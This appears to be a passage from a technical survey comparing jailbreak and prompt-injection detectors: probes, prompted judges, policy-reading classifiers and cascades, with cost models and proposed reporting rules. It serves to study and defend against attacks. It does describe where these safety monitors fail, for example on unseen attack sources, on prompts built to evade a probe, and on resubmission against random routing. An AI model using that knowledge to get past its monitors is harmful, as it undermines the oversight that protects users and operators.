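All twelve of these attack families were already public, but an operator also faces attacks that nobody has collected yet. Researchers simulate these unseen attacks by leaving a whole type of attack, or a whole source of prompts, out of training.

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on four of five jailbreak types at a time and tested it on the fifth. BERT caught 92% to 100% of the left-out type, and did worst on the type least like the others. The result is encouraging, but the test was mild. Nearly all the prompts came from one collection, and three of the five types were closely related, so leaving out one of those kept two similar types in training. A classifier with a little over 80% accuracy had also assigned most of the type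 labels, so some examples of the left-out type may have stayed in the training data.

Testing on sources left out of training gives lower scores. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts and trained probes on four language models. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, AUROC was above 0.99 for every model. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested on it, AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.92. The true drop may be larger, because Fomin chose each probe's layer by its accuracy on the left-out datasets.

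The likely reason is that a probe can do well by recognising where a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so knowing the dataset was enough to label the prompt correctly. A simple classifier identified the source of a prompt from the model's activations 89% of the time. The early-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) showed the same weakness. It told two harmless collections apart with an AUROC of 0.866, but harmful prompts from harmless ones with only 0.643.

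Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. Removing the activation-space directions that best identified the source lowered accuracy slightly, apparently because some of those directions also carried information about harm.

Whether a new type of prompt is harder for a detector than a new source depends on what data remains in training. Accuracy on plain harmful requests was 71% when one dataset of them was left out at a time, but 45% when both were left out together. For jailbreaks, the same change shifted accuracy by only one point. The two datasets of harmful requests are very similar, so leaving out one still left a good substitute in training. Even less may change if only the subject of the request is new. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) tested a detector on harmful goals missing from its calibration data and found a small drop in most cases.

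The choice of test measure can hide failures on new sources. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, trained detectors on four sources of jailbreaks and tested them on five others. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The best classifiers based on word counts scored about 0.96 on familiar sources and below 0.43 on new ones, and a fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.974 to 0.795. But 97% of the new test prompts were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.985. PromptGuard, an existing detector, scored 0.984 by flagging all 100 harmless prompts along with the attacks.

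### Does the zero-shot judge do better on new sources?

Fomin compared the probe with a zero-shot judge based on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, at the same false-alarm rate of 4.4%. The probe was tested only on datasets left out of its training. This might be expected to favour the judge, which is prompted and so has no training set to leave datasets out of.

| Kind of prompt | Probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|
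| Plain harmful requests | 67.0% | 85.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 62.7% | 60.0% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 64.9% | 7.1% |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 63.4% | 31.8% |

The judge did better where the harm was stated openly, and the probe did clearly better on the attacks least like an ordinary harmful request. But the result depends heavily on the judge's prompt. Four versions of it caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions, with false-alarm rates from 0.5% to 18.9%. The best usable version included three examples and caught 46%, against 68% for the probe at about the same false-alarm rate. An 8-billion-parameter model is also a weak judge by 2026 standards, so the comparison shows how best to use that model but can't show how a strong judge would do.

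Tightening the false-alarm limit to 0.4% changed the ranking again. The newer PromptGuard 2, a small trained classifier, caught 49% of jailbreaks, while the probe caught only 20%. But Fomin could keep each test dataset out of the probe's training data and had no control over PromptGuard 2's. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) notes the same limitation in its own benchmark, where the split between familiar and new datasets applies only to the detectors its researchers trained.

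### Prompts that appear in more than one dataset

Leaving a dataset out of training achieves little if its prompts also appear in the training data, and collections of jailbreaks often borrow from each other. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trains on one public dataset and tests on 200 prompts from another collection, half of them jailbreaks. The training dataset's creators report drawing their jailbreaks from that same collection, so some test prompts could be copies of training prompts unless the researchers removed them.

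Majhi and colleagues' best result on new sources has a similar problem. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.997 on the five test sources, but it had trained on a random 70% of the prompts from all nine sources, including those five. About 70% of the test prompts would therefore have been in its training set unless the researchers removed them. The 0.795 is the better guide to how it handles an unfamiliar source.

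Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. A detector that has memorised these will raise fewer false alarms in the test than in use. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* removes duplicates within and between datasets, but this leaves in prompts that look different but have the same content. For example, the SAA prompts released with MTK all contain the same request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK caught 11% of these on Llama-2 and less than 2% on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so its failure was not limited to one request.

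Instead of hoping that a detector will generalise, an operator could try to notice when attacks stop resembling the known ones. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, keep a calibration set for each known source of attacks. For a new prompt x and a source k with n_k calibration prompts, they calculate

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \text{calibration prompts at least as unusual for source } k \text{ as } x}{n_k + 1}$$

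A small value means that x would be unusual for that source. Their monitor averages the evidence over ten prompts and raises an alarm if no known source fits them for three steps in a row. Adding either this monitor or one with a longer memory to MTK or PromptGuard 2 caught another 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that had originally succeeded. The ten-prompt monitor detected 46% of unseen sources, and the longer-memory one detected 65%. Both take a stream of attack prompts as input, but most real traffic is harmless, so an operator would first have to separate out the suspicious prompts. The monitors also add to the label budget, because each known source needs its own labeled examples.

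### A model that reads the policy

A policy reader classifies text using a written rule instead of examples. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open policy readers, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The developer supplies a policy along with each text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the approach began with an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which the company trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. The method is therefore zero-shot for a new policy, but it relies on earlier training with labelled judgements under other policies.

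OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results:

| Model | Correct on several policies at once | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
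| gpt-oss-120b, the original model | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, the original model | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column look low because a text counts as correct only if the model is right about every policy. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would score 48%. Training the original models to apply policies raised this score by 12 to 14 points, but raised F1 on the two public datasets by only 2.5 to 4.2 points. OpenAI wrote the policies for the first two tests and adapted its own for the third, so the models might do worse with a policy written by someone else.

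OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still perform better than the policy reader, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. It gives no figures for such a classifier, so we don't know how much better it performs or where the break-even point is. The statement is still informative because OpenAI has the most reason to favour the policy reader.

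These tests also measure how well the models detect content that breaks a policy, rather than jailbreaks. OpenAI did test how well the models resist jailbreaks when used as chatbots, but it advises against that use. That test doesn't measure how well they apply a policy to text written to mislead them.

### Accuracy or a policy that can change

Giving up some accuracy to use a policy reader makes the most sense when the rules change often. Suppose a company has trained a classifier on 20,000 labeled prompts and then decides to allow questions about picking locks. It has to find and correct the labels that are now wrong and then retrain the classifier, whereas with a policy reader it would only have to edit a sentence of the policy.

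In tests by Majhi and colleagues, Llama-Guard-3-1B, a trained content classifier with a fixed policy, scored an F1 of zero on jailbreaks. Its 14 categories of harm don't include attempts to get around a model's safety training, so it correctly marked nearly all the prompts as safe under its own rules. Adding the missing category means retraining such a classifier, whereas a model that reads a written policy only needs a definition, though it may not apply the definition well.

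After editing a policy, an operator still needs labeled prompts to check the effect. In Fomin's experiment, changing the judge's wording raised the false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%, which nobody could have predicted from the text. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 harmless prompts labeled under the new policy, rather than tens of thousands.

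Being able to rewrite the rules also matters less when the attacks change but the rules don't, which is the usual problem with jailbreaks. If a company has always banned weapons instructions, rewriting the ban helps little when someone finds a new way to ask for them. Trained detectors can miss new attacks too. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a mid-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts designed to evade it.

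According to OpenAI, a trained classifier is the better choice when the policy is stable and the operator has many labels from its own traffic. A policy reader is better for a new product whose rules may change every month, even if it is several points less accurate, because the labels would be out of date before a classifier was ready. OpenAI uses both in areas such as biology and self-harm, where small classifiers select content for Safety Reasoner to review.

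## Counting the cost of computation and labelling

Most of a classifier's cost comes from paying people to label its training data before it is deployed. A policy reader or a prompted judge costs little to set up, but it runs a large model on every query. Converting labels and computation to dollars shows which method is cheaper for a given number of queries.

### One scale for both

The total cost of a detector after N queries is roughly

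$$C(N) = L\,p + T + N\,c$$

where L is the number of labels, p is the price of each, T is the cost of training and c is the cost of one query.

Suppose a probe needs 1,000 labels at $2 each and costs almost nothing to train or run, while a prompted judge needs no labels and costs $0.001 per query. The probe costs $2,000 however much the operator uses it. The judge reaches that total after

$$N = \frac{\$2{,}000}{\$0.001} = 2{,}000{,}000 \text{ queries}$$

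A service with 10,000 queries a day would take 200 days to get there.

This break-even volume assumes that the two detectors are equally accurate. If the judge catches one more wrong answer per thousand queries than the other detector, and each missed wrong answer costs the operator $5, the judge saves an extra $0.005 per query. It would then be cheaper overall at any volume.

The result also depends on the price of a label. *Distill or Annotate?* (Kang, Xu and Ritter, 2023) estimated prices of $0.13 to $0.37 per label for six language datasets. In the example, the break-even volume falls to 200,000 queries at $0.20 per label and rises to 20 million at $20 for an expert's label. If the judge's developer used 500 labels at $2 each to choose the prompt, the judge also has an initial cost of $1,000, and the break-even volume is one million.

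Computation can sometimes replace labels. Kang, Xu and Ritter started with a small fact-checking model that was 67.2% accurate after training on 5,000 labels. For about $100, they trained a much larger model on the same labels and had the small one imitate it, which raised the small model's accuracy to 74.2%. Reaching 74.0% with more labels instead cost $1,032. They left out engineers' pay, which they treated as fixed, but a day of an engineer's time can cost as much as several hundred labels.

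### When the data change

The probe is cheaper than the judge only if its labels stay useful for long enough. If the 1,000 labels go out of date after 90 days, the service with 10,000 queries a day will have handled 900,000 queries. The judge would have cost $900 and the probe $2,000.

Fewer labels may be enough to update a probe that already works. After the first 1,000, the costs for each 90-day period would be:

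| New labels per period | Cost at $2 each | Daily queries at which the probe is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,000 | About 22,000 |
| 100 | $200 | About 2,200 |
| 32 | $64 | About 700 |

Labels are the main recurring cost because retraining a small model takes little computation. *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams* (2024) calculates that even updating small models on every example adds negligible computation compared with running a 70-billion-parameter model. The judge also has some recurring label costs because the operator needs fresh labels to check that it still works.

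### The Gemini misuse probes

At a large company, the cost of queries can matter far more than the cost of labels. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compared probes with prompted judges for flagging requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, and Google has since deployed probes informed by the findings.

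| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 1,206 short prompts | 8,283 short prompts, none about coding | 33,132 short prompts about coding, and 812 very long ones |
| Harmless security questions | Included, without a separate count | None | Single questions and conversations |
| Attacks | 1,928 short prompts and 41 conversations | 483 short prompts | Short and long prompts, conversations, known jailbreaks, and attacks rewritten as stories |

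The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt can miss one harmful request in that much code. The selected probe therefore scores every run of ten tokens, weighting the tokens by learned attention, and takes the highest score.

The judges were three Gemini 2.5 models, from the small Flash Lite to the large Pro, all with the same prompt. The main measure was a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on security questions 2. Some of the results were:

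| Detector | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed jailbreaks | Missed attacks rewritten as stories | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

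The selected probe performed nearly as well as the two larger judges at less than a ten-thousandth of their cost per query. That figure excludes the cost of the labels, some of which came from security experts, but this cost can be small per query for a service that handles many millions of queries.

The published weighted errors match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the stated 5. With the stated weights, the error is about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for both Pro and the selected probe, so Flash keeps its lead over the probe but Pro is only barely ahead of it.

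### Who had the advantage?

The two sides had very different help:

| Difference | Favours |
|---|---|
| The probe had 3,175 training prompts and 8,766 validation prompts | Probe |
| The researchers trained each probe design with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the best validation score | Probe |
| They set the probe's threshold to minimise the weighted error, while the judges gave only a yes or no | Probe |
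| The judges had one prompt, and Pro had the minimum allowance for reasoning | Probe |
| The test prompts deliberately differed from the probe's training data | Judges |

Choosing among seeds typically lowered the test error by only 0.3 percentage points, whereas the best probe design beat the simple linear one by 3.9 points. Kramár and colleagues also picked their main probe after seeing test results, but three other versions had lower test errors, so luck in that choice can't explain much of its result.

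The threshold had a larger effect. When missed attacks had a fifth of the weight, the selected probe's error was 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The researchers had adjusted the probe's threshold to suit these weights, while the judges' answers stayed the same. This weighted error was their original measure, but they dropped it because it led to very high rates of missed attacks. After the change, the probe no longer had the lowest error.

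They tried eight other prompts for the judges and revised some after looking at mistakes on labelled examples. None reduced both false alarms and missed attacks compared with the original. But they wrote these prompts by hand and tested them only on short inputs, so a longer search might have found a better one.

The probe scored below Flash on the main measure even though most of these differences favour the probe, so the experiment gives no reason to think that probes are more accurate than judges. It does support the claim about cost, because a better prompt wouldn't make a judge thousands of times cheaper.

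The small differences in error are uncertain. Flash raised false alarms on 6 of the 812 long harmless prompts and the selected probe on 10, and this difference of four prompts accounts for more than a third of the published gap between the two. The error bars are wide, and most overlap. They also measure different things. A probe's error bar shows how much its result would vary with another 100 seeds, but doesn't include chance in the choice of test prompts, which is all that a judge's error bar measures. Neither error bar shows how much a judge's result would vary with another instruction.

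### Ten samples against one

Semantic entropy needs fewer labels than a probe but more computation per query. Kossen and colleagues put the increase at five- to tenfold. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 20 samples and also counts the computation needed to compare their meanings. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. A probe needs only one run of the model, and some of Kossen and colleagues' probes read the activations before the model starts its answer.

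If one answer costs $0.001, the ten extra samples for semantic entropy add $0.01 to each query. A probe trained on $2,000 worth of labels would then be cheaper than semantic entropy after 200,000 queries.

Semantic entropy uses about ten times as much computation as a single-pass method, but the single-pass method could use more too. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) notes that researchers can compute a single-pass score on several generated answers and average the results. If they leave this averaged version out of the comparison, they may credit semantic entropy with a gain that came from extra sampling.

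*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared two elaborate methods for improving language models' reasoning with simply sampling many answers and taking the most common. In one method, copies of a model debate, and in the other, a model criticises its own attempts. With a limit of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question for each method, simple sampling did at least as well on every dataset.

Semantic entropy clearly beat Farquhar and colleagues' baseline of entropy over wordings, which takes the same number of samples. Grouping the answers by meaning therefore improved on sampling alone, at least on those models. But in the ProbeDrift tests on short answers from Llama, answer probability from a single run did better than semantic entropy, so the extra samples gave no benefit.

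A researcher who claims that grouping samples by meaning helps should give the competing method the same number of samples. An operator who would never draw ten samples per question needs to see how the single-pass method performs with its usual one. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) helps here by marking the best single-run method separately in its results. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) varies the number of samples by question, stopping once its estimate of semantic entropy is precise enough.

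### The cost-accuracy frontier

With more than two detectors, it helps to plot each one's error against its cost. A detector is on the cost-accuracy frontier if no other option is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Here is an invented example:

| Detector | Cost per 1,000 queries | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | About $0 | 4.0% |
| Small judge | $0.60 | 3.5% |
| Large judge | $1.00 | 2.0% |

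The small judge is a poor choice, although all three systems seem to be on the frontier because each is either cheaper or more accurate than any other. An operator could do better for the same $0.60 by sending a random 60% of queries to the large judge and the rest to the probe, with an error of 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 4.0, or 2.8%. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) uses this argument to justify drawing the frontier with straight lines between the best systems.

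Expensive models are often not on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found the most expensive model on that frontier in only one of nine benchmarks for AI agents.

Kramár and colleagues point out that random mixing has a security drawback because an attacker can resubmit a prompt until it gets the treatment they want.

### Using both

A better plan is to let the probe decide which queries the judge sees. In a two-stage system, or cascade, the cost per query is

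$$c = c_{\text{probe}} + d\,c_{\text{judge}}$$

where d is the share of queries that the probe passes on. McKenzie and colleagues had already combined probes and judges in this way for high-stakes conversations. Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high, and send the cases in between to Flash.

Passing on about 8% of cases gave a lower error than either detector had alone. This is possible because the two make different mistakes. The probe missed far fewer jailbreaks than Flash did, but about twice as many of the attacks rewritten as stories.

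The exact saving is unclear. An appendix puts the share passed on at about 3%, and the paper also reports a cascade that beat Flash at a fiftieth of its cost. The lead in accuracy is less certain than the saving, because the error bars overlap here too and the researchers varied the cascade's thresholds and plotted the results on test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter, but the method has two thresholds.

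*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a second measurement of the savings, from Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. The first design screened all traffic with a small language model, which used a third as much compute as the main classifier and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The total was 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the main classifier on everything. The second design replaced the small model with a probe that passed on 5.5% of traffic. The probe uses almost no compute, so the total fell to about 5.5%, an eightfold saving over the first design.

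The final system took about a fortieth of the computation of their earlier single classifier, partly because they had moved to newer models and more efficient code. Anthropic estimates that these safeguards add about 1% to the computation needed to run its chatbot, down from 23.7% for the first generation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion operations for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

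For an operator who can run both the probe and the judge, what each adds to the other often matters more than which is more accurate alone. Suppose judge A is right on 98% of all prompts but on only 70% of those that are hard for the probe, while judge B is right on 97% of all prompts and 85% of the hard ones. Judge B is the better second stage, despite its slightly lower overall accuracy, because it is more accurate on the prompts where the probe needs help.

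A cascade still needs labelled data for the probe, and an attack that the probe confidently marks as harmless never reaches the judge. Comparing the probe and the judge directly is also still useful to anyone who can run only one of them, such as a company without access to its model's activations.

### Prices and physical quantities

These dollar figures will soon be out of date, though how soon is disputed. Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, counted the tokens each model used as well as their price, and found a factor of 5 to 10. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked at list prices across the market instead of only the cheapest capable models, and found that the price per token at constant quality fell by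 about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last six months of that period. The prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year.

In the example with $2,000 worth of labels, these rates have very different effects on the break-even volume after one year:

| Change in the judge's cost per query | Break-even volume |
|---|---|
| 7% lower, if the operator keeps the same model | 2.1 million |
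| 40% lower | 3.3 million |
| Five times lower | 10 million |
| Ten times lower | 20 million |

Costs can also rise. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the most capable models on benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and generated more reasoning text. An operator who always upgrades to the best judge could pay more per query even as tokens get cheaper. More recently, Fortune (2026) reported that buyers were starting to treat tokens as an interchangeable commodity, which may push prices down again.

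Quantities such as token counts remain useful after prices change. If a paper names the model used as a judge and reports that it processed 600 input tokens and generated five, a reader can calculate the cost at today's price. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) recommends reporting raw measures such as tokens, calls and delay before combining them into one figure. For labels, the equivalent measures are the number of labels, the minutes each one took and the expertise required.

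Counts of operations or tokens can't replace prices. Kang, Xu and Ritter preferred the rental price of a graphics processor to a count of operations, because the count doesn't reflect real running time or cost. Tokens from different models aren't equivalent. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the researchers counted tokens, but in only one when they counted dollars.

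Some comparisons hardly depend on prices. Ten samples from a model cost about ten times as much as one, whatever a token costs. Even at a tenth of their current price, the Gemini judges would cost more than 1,000 times as much per query as the probe.

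## What an honest report should state

A reader can judge a comparison only if the paper lists what each method used. Consider this invented abstract:

> We present ClearCheck, a zero-shot detector of wrong answers that requires no labelled data. It reaches an AUROC of 0.84 on trivia questions, outperforming supervised methods (0.81).

If the developers kept good records, they could add a resource table:

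| | ClearCheck, a prompted judge | The supervised method, a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for fitting | 0 | 200 |
| Labels for choosing a version | 500, to choose the prompt | 0 |
| Labels for thresholds or stored examples | 0 | 0 |
| All labels | 500 | 200 |
| Versions tried | 40 prompts | 1, reading the last layer |
| Runs | 1 | 1 |
| Test questions | Same source as the 500 | Same source as the 200 |
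| Earlier training on similar tasks | Unknown | Unknown |
| Computation per answer | One run of a 70-billion-parameter model | Almost none |

The "zero-shot" detector used two and a half times as many labels as its rival, and "supervised methods" turns out to mean one untuned probe. Without running anything new, the developers could write:

> ClearCheck scored 0.84 on trivia questions with the best of 40 prompts, chosen using 500 labelled answers. An untuned linear probe fitted to 200 labels scored 0.81.

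This is true, but it doesn't tell anyone which detector to use.

### Eight rules

1. State the question that the comparison answers. A test with equal labels, for instance, can't show which tool to buy. The rule costs one sentence. Its weakness is that authors can pick the question after seeing the results, which only a plan written beforehand would prevent.

2. List every label by purpose, for every method. The purposes are fitting, choosing a version, finding a sign, setting a threshold, and supplying stored or prompted examples. A total alone hides too much, because fitting draws far more information from 500 labels than choosing among ten prompts does. The count is easy to keep from the start and hard to reconstruct later. It also leaves out labels from a model's earlier training, which may matter more. Outsiders usually can't count those, so the table should name the model and say "unknown"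 instead of zero.

3. Give the number of versions tried for each method, including handwritten prompts and abandoned runs. One long prompt search raised a model's accuracy in mathematics by seven points. Keeping count takes only a log. But trials mean different things for different methods, so authors should report hours too. Until everyone has to report these numbers, developers who do will look worse than those who don't.

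4. Include the strongest cheap baseline from the other side, and a supervised ceiling marked as one. A paper on a probe needs answer probability and a sensible prompt. A paper on a judge needs a regression fitted to the labels that chose its prompt. On short answers from new sources, answer probability beat nearly every probe that Stacey and colleagues tested. These baselines usually take hours, whereas a ceiling can take thousands of labels from the test source, so it may be possible only on public datasets. Critics can always ask for more, so authors may stop at cheap baselines that could explain the result.

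5. Test at least one near shift and one far shift. The detector SATMD held up when its training data came from nine other datasets, but did worse than chance when it came from medical questions alone. The rule requires labelled data from more sources, though Stacey and colleagues have released their training and test splits as a software library. Nobody has an agreed measure of distance, so authors could call an easy shift far. They should therefore say what changed: the source, the subject, the length of the answers or the task. One of the shifts should use real data, because positive claims about robustness often rest on synthetic tests.

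6. Repeat the experiment with several seeds, and with several draws of any stored examples. Reimers and Gurevych found "significant" differences between identical networks in up to 29% of comparisons, and MTK caught anywhere from none to all of one attack family depending on the draw. Five repeats take minutes for a probe but may be unaffordable for a large fine-tuned model. Someone who can afford only one run should say so and not claim a small lead.

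7. Give the detection rate at a false-alarm rate that an operator could accept, along with the false-alarm rate actually reached and the data that set the threshold. A detector with a higher AUROC can still catch fewer attacks at 1%, as MTK did on Llama-3. Checking a rate that low takes about 1,500 harmless examples. No single rate suits every operator, so it helps to report two, such as 1% and 5%.

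8. Limit the claim to the resources tested. If the authors ran one probe, the abstract shouldn't mention "supervised methods". The cost is attention, since a narrow claim is harder to sell. Readers also want a general lesson, and a claim that lists every condition may not give them one. Authors can still offer the lesson as a conjecture, after the result.

### The claim after more experiments

Suppose ClearCheck's developers ask which detector makes better use of 500 labels. They give the probe the same 500 answers and 40 trials of its own, then repeat the procedure with five draws of 500, choosing the prompt again each time. Both detectors use the same additional 1,500 right answers to set thresholds. The ceiling is a probe trained on 5,000 labels from each test's own source.

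| Test | ClearCheck | Probe | Answer probability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, same source (AUROC) | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Trivia, another source (AUROC) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Medical questions with long answers (AUROC) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Trivia, same source (caught at 1% false alarms) | 21% | 29% | 12% | 38% |

The AUROCs on trivia vary by about 0.02 between draws, so neither detector has a dependable lead there. At 1% false alarms the probe wins in all five draws, and on medical questions the judge does. The developers can now write:

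> Given the same 500 labelled trivia answers, a prompted judge and a linear probe detected wrong answers about equally well (AUROC 0.83 and 0.85). At a 1% false alarm rate, the probe caught 29% of wrong answers and the judge caught 21%, with thresholds set on 1,500 further answers. The judge did better on long medical answers (0.78 against 0.66), but it runs a 70-billion-parameter model on every answer.

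An honest report should state that the judge performed better than supervised methods on unfamiliar questions, which is a result an operator can use. It should not claim that the judge beat supervised methods in general.

### What existing checklists ask

Authors already fill in long checklists. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main language processing conferences, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) both require one with every submission. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 items for researchers in other sciences who use machine learning as evidence, and 19 researchers from several fields agreed on them. AAAI, a general AI conference, has a *Reproducibility Checklist* (2023).

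Most of the eight rules extend something in these checklists or in the research described earlier. The last column marks what is proposed here:

| Rule | Already in published work | Proposed here |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Dhar and colleagues: state an explicit hypothesis | Say whether it concerns equal resources, practical use or a range of budgets |
| Labels | Perez and colleagues: count every label. ACL Rolling Review: give the size of each data split and say which data chose the settings | A separate count for each purpose |
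| Tuning | AAAI: give the number and range of values tried for each setting | Prompt attempts, and the same figures for rival methods |
| Baselines | REFORMS: justify the baselines and explain how they were optimised | One from the other side, and a marked ceiling |
| New data | Stacey and colleagues: test progressively larger shifts | A minimum of one near and one far |
| Repeats | ACL Rolling Review: say whether a result is a single run, a mean or a maximum. NeurIPS: say what the error bars cover | Fresh draws of stored examples |
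| False alarms | Tehabsim and colleagues: detection at fixed false-alarm rates | The same for any detector that raises alarms |
| Claim | NeurIPS: match claims to results and to how far they generalise | Name the labels and rivals in the claim itself |

ClearCheck's developers could answer the questions from ACL Rolling Review truthfully and keep their original abstract. They would report a validation set of 500 answers and say they used it to choose the prompt. The questions don't cover whether a method with a validation set of that size should be called zero-shot, or whether its rival had one too. The guidance covers tuning by hand and asks for the results of searches even if the authors stopped them early, but it doesn't mention prompts. An earlier version, ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* for the 2021 conference, was stricter in that it asked for the exact number of training and evaluation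 runs.

NeurIPS asks how authors chose their settings and whether the project used more computation than the reported experiments, for instance on failed runs. It also asks for scripts for the baselines as well as the new method. These scripts let other people rerun a baseline exactly, but they would still have to check whether it was badly tuned.

REFORMS is better on this point. Its guidance warns that baselines may be weak if researchers selected them by a different procedure from the new method. However, REFORMS excludes research on machine learning methods, which includes most papers that compare a new probe with a judge. It says only that parts of it could be useful for such research.

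Dhar and colleagues checked the ACL and NeurIPS checklists against their 22 kinds of complaint about evaluation. The ACL checklist addresses eight and the NeurIPS checklist six, even when a question that touches any part of a complaint counts as addressing it. Neither has a question on experimental design, the category that includes fair comparison. Their own checklist includes a question on how baselines, controls and comparison settings support a fair comparison. They recommend marking each item as addressed, open or not applicable, with a reason, and warn that nobody has validated their checklist as a way to score papers.

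Reviewers could also ask these questions. In its guidelines for reviewers of papers on evaluation and datasets, NeurIPS (2026) tells them to reflect on authors' evaluative claims. This allows a question about labels, but reviewers have to think of it themselves.

### Do checklists change what researchers do?

According to Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce the results, and more than 75% did after the conference introduced a checklist in 2019. But the checklist was part of a larger programme that also included a policy on submitting code, so we can't attribute the whole increase to it. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for evaluating a paper. For 36% of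 the papers, the authors answered that error bars didn't apply to their results, which is hard to believe of so many.

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, studied authors' answers to a reproducibility checklist for 10,405 submissions to language processing conferences. Authors reported more about their experiments than in a sample of 50 papers from 2018, though the improvement may then have stalled. The comparison is biased in the checklist's favor, because researchers read the 2018 papers to get the earlier figures, while the later figures are authors' own answers. Papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, which gives authors a reason to tick "yes". About 77% of reviewers who gave feedback found the checklist at least somewhat useful.

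A newer study could look at the reasons authors gave as well as their ticks. ACL Rolling Review (2025), in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, announced that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers from that year's EMNLP conference onwards. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, then analysed the checklists of 3,214 papers. In the main track:

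- 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were missing or very short, at ten words or fewer;
- 15.5% of checklists contradicted themselves, for example by saying that a paper used no datasets or code and then that it documented them;
- authors answered the questions on experiments more fully than those on ethics, and only 2.8% of checklists contradicted themselves there.

Counting words is a harsh test, because one of the explanations that Jinnath and Zhao offer as a good example has eight words and would fail. The good results on experiments are uncertain too, because the researchers didn't check whether the sections cited for a "yes" contained the information. They did find some cited sections that didn't among the answers to the question about risks.

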